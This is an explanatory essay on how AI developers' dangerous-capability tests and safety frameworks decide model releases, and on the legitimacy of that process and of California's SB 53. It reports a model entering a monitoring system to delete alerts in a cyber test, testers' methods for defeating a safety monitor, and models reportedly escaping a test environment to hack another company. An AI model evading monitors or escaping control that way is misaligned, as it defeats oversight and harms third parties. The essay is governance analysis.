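# When AI developers' own dangerous-capability tests decide a release: the legitimacy of private evaluation procedures

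## How a test of dangerous capabilities becomes a release decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Usually the same company writes the procedure, runs most of the tests, interprets the scores and decides how to respond, under rules it can change. It publishes part of those rules in a safety framework, which sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision rules for severe risks, and part of the results in a system card, a report released with the model. It keeps the rest private. People who study AI governance disagree about what could make such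 a release decision legitimate: the developer's own judgement, rules it has published, checks by independent outsiders, or the authority of a government.

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a written company policy that ties test results to safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has since rewritten it more than once. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier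 AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish one, so the number may have grown since.

All twelve documents describe measures against misuse of a deployed model, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it. METR found capability thresholds in nine, meaning levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards or a halt are called for. Nine also give conditions for halting deployment, nine say when or how often to test, and eight give conditions for halting development. Surprisingly, only seven state an intention to bring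 out the model's full abilities during testing, though a test that fails to do so can give a dangerous model a reassuring score. METR counted whether each element is present, but how demanding it is varies a lot between companies.

### One model, from threat to sign-off

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the process into four steps. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and trigger some action, such as withholding the model, if the model succeeds. Inside a company, someone also has to set the threshold, choose the safeguards, sign off on the decision and decide what to publish.

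GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and long computer tasks that OpenAI announced on 5 February 2026, is a useful example, partly because OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is detailed and the verdict was close. The rules that applied to it were in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

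The process starts with a threat model, which describes who could do what harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would make the difference. OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its staff draft the threat models with advice from outside experts, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, approves them. For cyberattacks, OpenAI reviewed past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that all of them had required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into access), automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The system card reports this conclusion but doesn't list the incidents.

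The next element is the capability threshold, for which OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at "Critical" could open a route with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes obstacles that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by running a whole attack by itself on "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" software flaws without human help. This definition is public, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

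Evaluators can't test for the harm itself without attacking someone, so they use proxies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes the common ones. A developer can compare the new model with an older one that it already considers safe enough. It can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique in the case of biological weapons. It can also simulate a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous steps with and without the model's help. Simulation gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used three cyber tests, one for each skill in its threat model, and stated each test's weaknesses.

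| Test | What the model had to do | Result, against GPT-5.2-Codex | Weakness that OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, professional level | Retrieve a hidden string by exploiting vulnerable software | About the same | Scripted attack paths and isolated skills |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | 90%, against 87% | Web applications only |
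| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step operation in an emulated network | 80% of scenarios, against 53% | Targets not hardened, and tidier than a real network |

Only the Cyber Range shows a large jump. The model had sixteen tries at each of fifteen scenarios, and one success counted as a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex passed twelve. In a scenario about evading defences, it first set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The test allowed this by oversight, and after OpenAI repaired it, the model failed the scenario. The episode is still informative in a way that the score is not, because the model found a route that the test's designers had not planned. OpenAI built the Cyber Range itself. Outsiders see a one-line description of each scenario and whether the model passed.

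A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI commits to testing with the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best supporting software available, and to treating the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. In the Capture the Flag test, GPT-5.3-Codex had a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals in the biology tests as successes, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for inability. Irregular, an outside security firm that also tested the model, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the agent when it gave up. The testers decide how much effort to make, and the public can see the settings they list but not the methods they didn't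 think of. This matters most for a low score, which can come from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the whole process assumes that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Reaching that score does not decide the outcome, because the group also exercises "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study.

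GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to cross the indicative thresholds on all three cyber tests. OpenAI regarded this as necessary but not sufficient for High, given the weaknesses in the table. Irregular's results did not resolve the doubt. The model solved 86% of its network-attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but scored slightly lower on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%). It solved none of the harder challenges, which require planning and carrying out a multi-stage operation under realistic constraints. OpenAI announced that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but that it would treat the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

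That decision favours more safeguards under uncertainty. Readers will find it harder to judge how close the call was, because the text of the system card does not state which scores count as crossing the threshold in the cyber tests. They can confirm that performance rose but have to take OpenAI's word that it passed the threshold.

After a verdict of High, the company's own rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. Staff describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are enough. In this case the safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier functions. OpenAI reports that testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six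 methods that worked on every sample request. The company concluded that these need not block the launch, since an attacker would still face the other safeguards. That conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk that the company made itself.

At OpenAI, "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, signs off on a release. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, can decide without it, and can accept any risk that remains after safeguards. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to separate the people who assess a model from those who build it, and to make clear who is accountable for the decision. Both measures improve the internal process, but neither gives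 anyone outside the company a vote on the release.

The last step is publication. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for deploying, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI says that outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and must submit what they want to publish for its approval, which it describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. So OpenAI has normally approved what these testers tell the public about a model before its release.

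### Rules on paper, rules in the drawer, and the gate inside the company

This chain involves three kinds of procedure, which raise different problems. The definition of High and the division of labour between the advisory group and the chief executive are published procedures, so an outsider can read them and, at least in principle, catch a breach. An unpublished procedure is a testing or decision rule that the company has written down but outsiders cannot read. The cut-off scores in the cyber tests seem to be an example. An unpublished rule can be as strict as a published one, or stricter, but outsiders cannot tell. They cannot judge unpublished evidence either. OpenAI describes its public account of the cyber safeguards as a summary of an internal report, which contained further details that attackers might have used.

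Other procedures are informal. A company follows them without formally adopting them, as when it surveys staff ad hoc or relies on an executive's sense of whether a model is ready. These categories overlap, since a published framework can include the phrase "holistic judgment", which lets the company weigh considerations informally in a way that no outsider can reconstruct.

It also matters whether a release gate, the decision point a model must pass before deployment, governs offering the model to the public or using it inside the company. Most discussion concerns public deployment. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this focus is mistaken because a powerful model can endanger the public before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended while it does research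 work. Crash tests make sense for cars because the main danger begins when they are sold. METR likens powerful AI more to dangerous pathogens, where precautions have to start in the laboratory.

OpenAI's rules set conditions for both external and internal deployment, though not equally. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal deployment. At Critical, safeguards must be in place even during development. Whether OpenAI followed its internal deployment rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was later disputed.

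### Legal, accepted, justified

*Legitimacy and the Constitution* (Fallon, 2005) distinguishes legal, sociological and moral legitimacy. The paper is about constitutional law, but the distinction fits a company's release decision well enough.

A release is legally valid if the company had the power to make it and broke no law in doing so. Until recently, safety frameworks had little to do with this because companies adopted them voluntarily. The California statute, as METR quotes it, now requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) responded to such duties, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a separate public document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, including internal practices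 that go beyond what the law requires. Legal validity therefore depends on some of the steps between a test and a release, while others are left to the company.

Acceptance by those affected is a fact about their attitudes, namely whether they regard the decision as proper. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three grounds on which an audience may accept an organisation. The audience may see its own interest served (pragmatic legitimacy), approve on normative grounds (moral legitimacy), or find the organisation's conduct comprehensible and familiar enough to take for granted (cognitive legitimacy). A software firm that wants a better coding model has a pragmatic reason to accept a release. A reader who has seen a system card with every launch for years, and no longer wonders who wrote the tests, has something like a cognitive one. Even moral legitimacy, in this sense, describes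 what an audience approves of. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005) notes that people can perceive an institution as legitimate because they hold false beliefs about it. Someone who wrongly supposed that a government agency had to clear GPT-5.3-Codex might accept its release for that reason alone.

Moral justification depends on whether good reasons support the decision, whatever people think of it. *Originalism and Legitimacy* (2020), a discussion of a later book by Fallon, shows how this differs from acceptance. An observer can report that a population accepts its legal system without endorsing that system, but cannot call it morally legitimate and stay neutral. A survey showing that the public trusts AI companies would therefore establish acceptance, but not whether the decision is justified.

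Procedural legitimacy is the standing a decision gains from how people reached it, regardless of whether it turns out well. The idea applies in all three senses, and it explains why people can still object to a release that proves harmless. Even if the company guessed correctly about the danger, it may have had no right to make that guess.

How much a developer's own test result should change an outsider's view of a model depends on how closely the test tracks the harm it stands in for, how hard the testers tried, how much the developer disclosed, and whether a bad result would have been made public. It can also depend on which way the result points. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out High capability, it took on extra safeguards and some embarrassment. An admission against the developer's interest deserves more credit than a reassuring result from the same developer.

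The other question is who has the right to impose the risk. Even if the tests are excellent and the report is candid, some danger remains, and most of the people exposed to it have no contract with the company and no say in its decisions. METR writes that models companies develop in secret put the public at risk without its "knowledge or consent". Publishing the results informs the public but doesn't obtain its consent. A hospital could learn from a flawless evaluation exactly how much GPT-5.3-Codex would help an intruder in its network, and still ask why OpenAI's chief executive should get to accept that risk on its behalf. A release could also have legitimate authority but weak evidence of safety, since a legislature might authorise it without adequate testing.

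## The case for leaving the procedure to the developer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the safety framework, the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. Defenders of this kind of arrangement argue that developers know the systems best and that the science moves too fast for fixed rules. They also think that strict rules can make test verdicts less honest, and that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. They mostly don't claim that companies have a right to the final say. Much of the best writing on this side comes from Holden Karnofsky, who has a stake in the matter. He worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite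 of its policy.

### Writing the rules while the science moves

Karnofsky (2024) compares AI with older industries in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. American nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators they define in advance. AI developers have nothing comparable. To assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would want to know which steps it can speed up, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and by how much. Karnofsky points out that they had no model with that ability to study, no past incidents and no statistics. Solid answers may come only after dangerous models exist, when the risk may already be large.

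Karnofsky proposes that AI companies develop risk management through "early release and iteration", as software companies do with their products. A company publishes a rough procedure, tries it, notices what goes wrong and revises it. Some people would instead delay AI development until risk management matures, and others would delay regulation, but Karnofsky finds both unappealing because maturity could take decades. His approach suits if-then commitments, which state that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place. Google DeepMind, for example, described its first framework in 2024 as exploratory. Karnofsky also offers critics a reasonable standard, which a company could fail. He asks them to worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

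Some of Anthropic's rules worked badly in practice. Anthropic (2026), in its policy's published history, describes a review from October 2024. The first version of the policy required tests every three months. Staff finished one round three days late because they were improving their elicitation, and the company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That version also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, which the company's methods could not predict with confidence. In a larger example, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the policy pushed Anthropic to strengthen its security, but worries that the focus on stolen model weights drew effort away from duller work that would protect against many more threats.

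Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Earlier versions listed required controls for each level of capability. The newer ones recommend that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but do not specify which tests should support it.

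Anthropic's biological tests show why. When it announced the rewrite in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. If the policy had named that trial as the deciding test, Anthropic would have had to judge new models on evidence about an old one.

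The same reasoning favours laws that make developers write, publish and follow a procedure but leave most of its content to them, roughly as California's does. Karnofsky advises policymakers to encourage the quick development and constant revision of safety practices, instead of choosing between detailed regulation and waiting. In his 2026 post, he adds that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. On this view, companies' experiments supply the content of later laws. Anthropic says its own policy and similar ones helped inform statutes in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice. Such laws share a drawback that Anthropic concedes about its own flexible standard, which is that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A law that leaves the content open can make a company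 follow its procedure, but it does less to correct a procedure that is weak.

Developers' expertise gives them a strong claim to a large part in designing the tests. Their engineers know how they trained the model, which tools bring out its abilities and which safeguards they can run reliably. But they also make mistakes in their own field. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

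A release decision also requires judging whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which Anthropic must address in regular Risk Reports under its 2026 policy. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special insight into how much danger other people should accept for the sake of a better coding assistant. In drug regulation, one of Karnofsky's own examples, the company usually knows its product better than the regulator does and produces much of the evidence, but the regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough. Developers' expertise is therefore a stronger reason to give them a leading role as advisers and testers than to give them the final decision.

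Supporters of this view also reply that, in practice, nobody else is ready to decide. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that no well-established organisations or procedures existed for reviewing its Risk Reports, and it described outside review as an experiment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, answer that a company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Some of this has since happened. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. The lack of alternatives is a decent reason to rely on developers for now, but it gets weaker as outsiders gain access and experience.

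A separate problem with iteration is that a procedure for preventing catastrophes can be badly wrong for years without any visible failure, and the first clear signal might be a catastrophe. The comparison with software tends to hide this, because a company that ships a bad app hears from its users within days. Trial and error works better where feedback is quick and easy to get. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so it can learn fairly soon when a defence fails, but it gets no comparable feedback on whether it has set a capability threshold at the right level.

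### The price of an honest verdict

Karnofsky describes from inside Anthropic how a strict rule can put pressure on a test. The company's earlier policy had two high thresholds, one for help with weapons of mass destruction and one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Staff generally understood that at these levels the company would have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach both thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

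Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have greatly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Karnofsky's remedy is to separate the description of a risk from the penalty for finding it. In a Risk Report, the company gives its assessment of the risk, and in most circumstances a bad finding doesn't oblige the company to stop. This should make it easier for staff to be candid. To keep pressure on itself to improve its safeguards, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it considers ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress. He expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders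 and poor performance reviews will still give staff a strong reason to meet the goals, though a weaker one than the threat of a halt.

Some past decisions fit his account. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards against biological misuse although it was unsure whether its model required them. OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The caution was manageable for both companies. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, much like the one a positive finding would have required. This took some work but did not prevent the release. There is no comparable case in which a developer openly faced a threshold whose crossing it could not accept,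 so outsiders can't tell how much the pressure would have influenced its decision.

The incentive argument depends on the premise that commercial pressure can influence the people who judge the tests, and this premise also counts against the developer. Someone who accepts it could just as well give the verdict to people who don't bear the cost of a delay. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a version of this objection, which is that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. He calls the failure graceful, though, because the company noticed it.

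Softer rules also remove only part of the pressure. A frank report of high risk can still put off customers and investors, or attract regulators. Some findings could also still lead to a delay under the new policy. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if two conditions are met. It must have, or be about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges how capable the model is and how large the lead is, so the temptation that Karnofsky describes could return here.

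Williams and Freund accept much of the incentive argument. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it is "grading its own homework". They also doubt that a report that admits unacceptable risk while defending deployment would cause as much alarm as a pause.

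There is a little evidence that an achievable public goal can move a company to act without the threat of a halt. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its defences against biological misuse, and compared the results with what outside bug hunters had found. This is weaker evidence of candour, because Anthropic assessed the result itself and had a strong incentive to announce a success.

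Karnofsky has two replies to worries about candour. The first is that outsiders can compare the reports companies publish and put pressure on those that do a poor job. The second, more fundamental reply is that he doubts a strict voluntary rule was ever a real option, because he does not believe it would make any leading AI company pause or slow down much unilaterally. If so, a strict rule would strain the company's testing for years and then be abandoned when it was needed. This is a strong answer to people who want tougher promises from companies, but it doesn't answer those who want someone else to make the decision, and it strengthens their case if Karnofsky is right about how companies behave.

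### When one company stops and the others carry on

The collective-action argument starts from the fact that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others kept training and deploying models without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic says this has not happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

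Karnofsky adds that a pause by one company might not even work as a warning. A company may spend a long time unable to show that the risk is low or to convince others that it is high, as Anthropic was after its biological tests. If it paused then, he expects that people would mostly think it was crying wolf and that some of its rivals would see an opportunity. He objects to promising a unilateral pause in advance, but leaves open that one could be the best choice in some future situation.

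Amodei makes a more hopeful case for keeping a careful company at the front, where it can start what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also admits to a tension, because the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

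The problem with the collective-action argument is that any developer can use it. If each continues because it sincerely believes it is more careful than its rivals, they all continue, including the ones that are wrong. The argument holds only for a company that really is more careful, and the public can't establish that from the company's account of its own tests. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards more powerful AI as well as one towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standard is badly inadequate.

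The length of the pause also matters, because Karnofsky worried about a halt that might last for years. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a much shorter, voluntary delay. It paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Anthropic had been on the stock market for eleven days. Amodei called the delays costly, but the shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

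One movement in a share price is weak evidence, and six weeks may be too short for a rival to gain much. Still, a developer seems able to withstand a delay of this length, so the fear of falling behind can't excuse it from every pause. The episode also gives some support to defenders of company discretion, because Anthropic delayed without a rule requiring it to, and Amodei said that no security or safety risk had prompted the delay. The same discretion would let the company drop the next delay if the market reacted differently.

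Even a sound collective-action argument would not give a company the right to impose the remaining risk. The argument may show that the public would be no safer if the company stopped, but it does not show that the people exposed to the model have accepted that risk.

Its defenders concede much of this. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Karnofsky agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. These writers therefore claim only temporary authority for the developer. Developers will partly determine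 how long it lasts, because they decide how much access outsiders get and have some influence over the laws that would replace their own rules.

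## The case for published rules that bind the developer

A developer can limit its own discretion and still make the release decision itself if it publishes its testing procedure, sets its thresholds before it knows how a new model will score, and follows the procedure even when the result is inconvenient. Supporters of this approach think a private procedure gains some legitimacy when the company meets these conditions. Outsiders can also learn more from the test, because the company cannot have chosen the pass mark to suit the score.

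Karnofsky doubts that a strict voluntary promise would make a leading company pause. A law can partly address that doubt by penalizing companies that break the promise. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws let a company write most of its own rules and then require it to follow them.

### Fuller's failed king

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), imagines a king called Rex who fails in eight ways to reform his country's legal system. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his code secret, and makes rules that apply to the past. He writes a code that nobody can understand, then one that contradicts itself, then one that demands the impossible. He amends the next code so often that his subjects can't keep up. When he finally has a decent code, his judgments bear no relation to it. Fuller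 thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways would not have made law at all, even bad law.

Four of Fuller's requirements matter most for a safety framework: publicity, clarity, constancy, and agreement between the rule and what officials do. OpenAI's cut-off scores for its cyber tests seem to fall short on publicity, and its phrase "holistic judgment" falls short on clarity, since nobody can predict a decision from it. Constancy is hard for developers who are still learning how to test. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer follows its own rules, because most of what it does happens inside the company.

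Fuller's principle that rules must not demand the impossible also supports the opposing case. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not have reached the security its earlier policy called for without stopping work, that rule was defective by Fuller's standard too, even if it was public and clear.

Fuller's theory doesn't exclude a company merely because it is private, since he counted the internal rules of clubs, churches and universities as law in his broad sense. But he had in mind a ruler and subjects who owe each other something. The government announces the rules, and citizens who obey them can expect it to judge them by those rules and no others. With a safety framework, the company writes the rule, has to obey it, and decides whether it has done so. People outside the company need the rule to check the company's behaviour rather than to guide their own. Publicity and clarity still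 matter, but mainly because they make a breach visible, so the most important requirement is that the company does what it wrote.

H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's best-known critic, objected that principles like these make rule-making effective without making it moral, and compared them to the principles of skilful poisoning. The objection applies here because a company could state plainly in its framework that it will accept a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, and then follow the framework exactly. Fuller had argued in an earlier exchange with Hart that people who must explain and justify their decisions tend to make better ones. That is plausible and a good reason to make companies publish their frameworks, but publishing doesn't give them permission to impose the risk.

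### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), tries to put those principles into practice.

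The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses "catastrophic risks", which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The law's threshold for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so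 a company that planned only for harms as severe as OpenAI's definition requires could miss risks the law covers.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Three match steps in the GPT-5.3-Codex decision: how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies safeguards in response to the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The other seven are the use of outside assessors, the adoption of recognised standards, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from internal use. The statute lets the company decide how to address each matter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill "does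 not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Since the start of 2026, a company that ignores its own policy has risked a lawsuit from the state, where previously it risked embarrassment. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its internal deployment rule for GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore also be a legal question.

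SB 53 does more to make procedures public than to settle them before the result is known. A company must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Fuller would probably have approved of requiring a justification, but the rule is weak on constancy because it imposes no waiting period. The text does not seem to stop a company from changing a threshold after seeing a model's score and publishing its justification up to a month later.

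Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can apparently comply without publishing the scores that count as crossing a threshold.

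Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute gives no official a routine right to read it, though the retained copy would help the state in a lawsuit.

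The public learns less about risks from internal use. A large developer sends summaries of its assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must keep the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the committee, an earlier draft had included these assessments in the public disclosures.

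Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

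A case tested this definition within seven months. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener considers the omission a mistake. The likely cause, based on the committee's analysis, is that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

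Outsiders can't see whether a company follows its framework, so they rely heavily on employees who can. SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

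However, the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a skipped test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still applies. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed eligibility. The committee adds that contractors lost protection. These limits weaken a law that depends heavily on insiders to reveal a breach.

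Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. A large developer faces up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time doesn't count as misleading. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the leading developers earn far more. The fine alone is unlikely to deter them, though a public finding that a company broke its safety rules might.

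Compliance with SB 53 doesn't protect a developer from claims under other laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). So the state can challenge conduct as dangerous without showing that the company broke a promise.

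### New York's version

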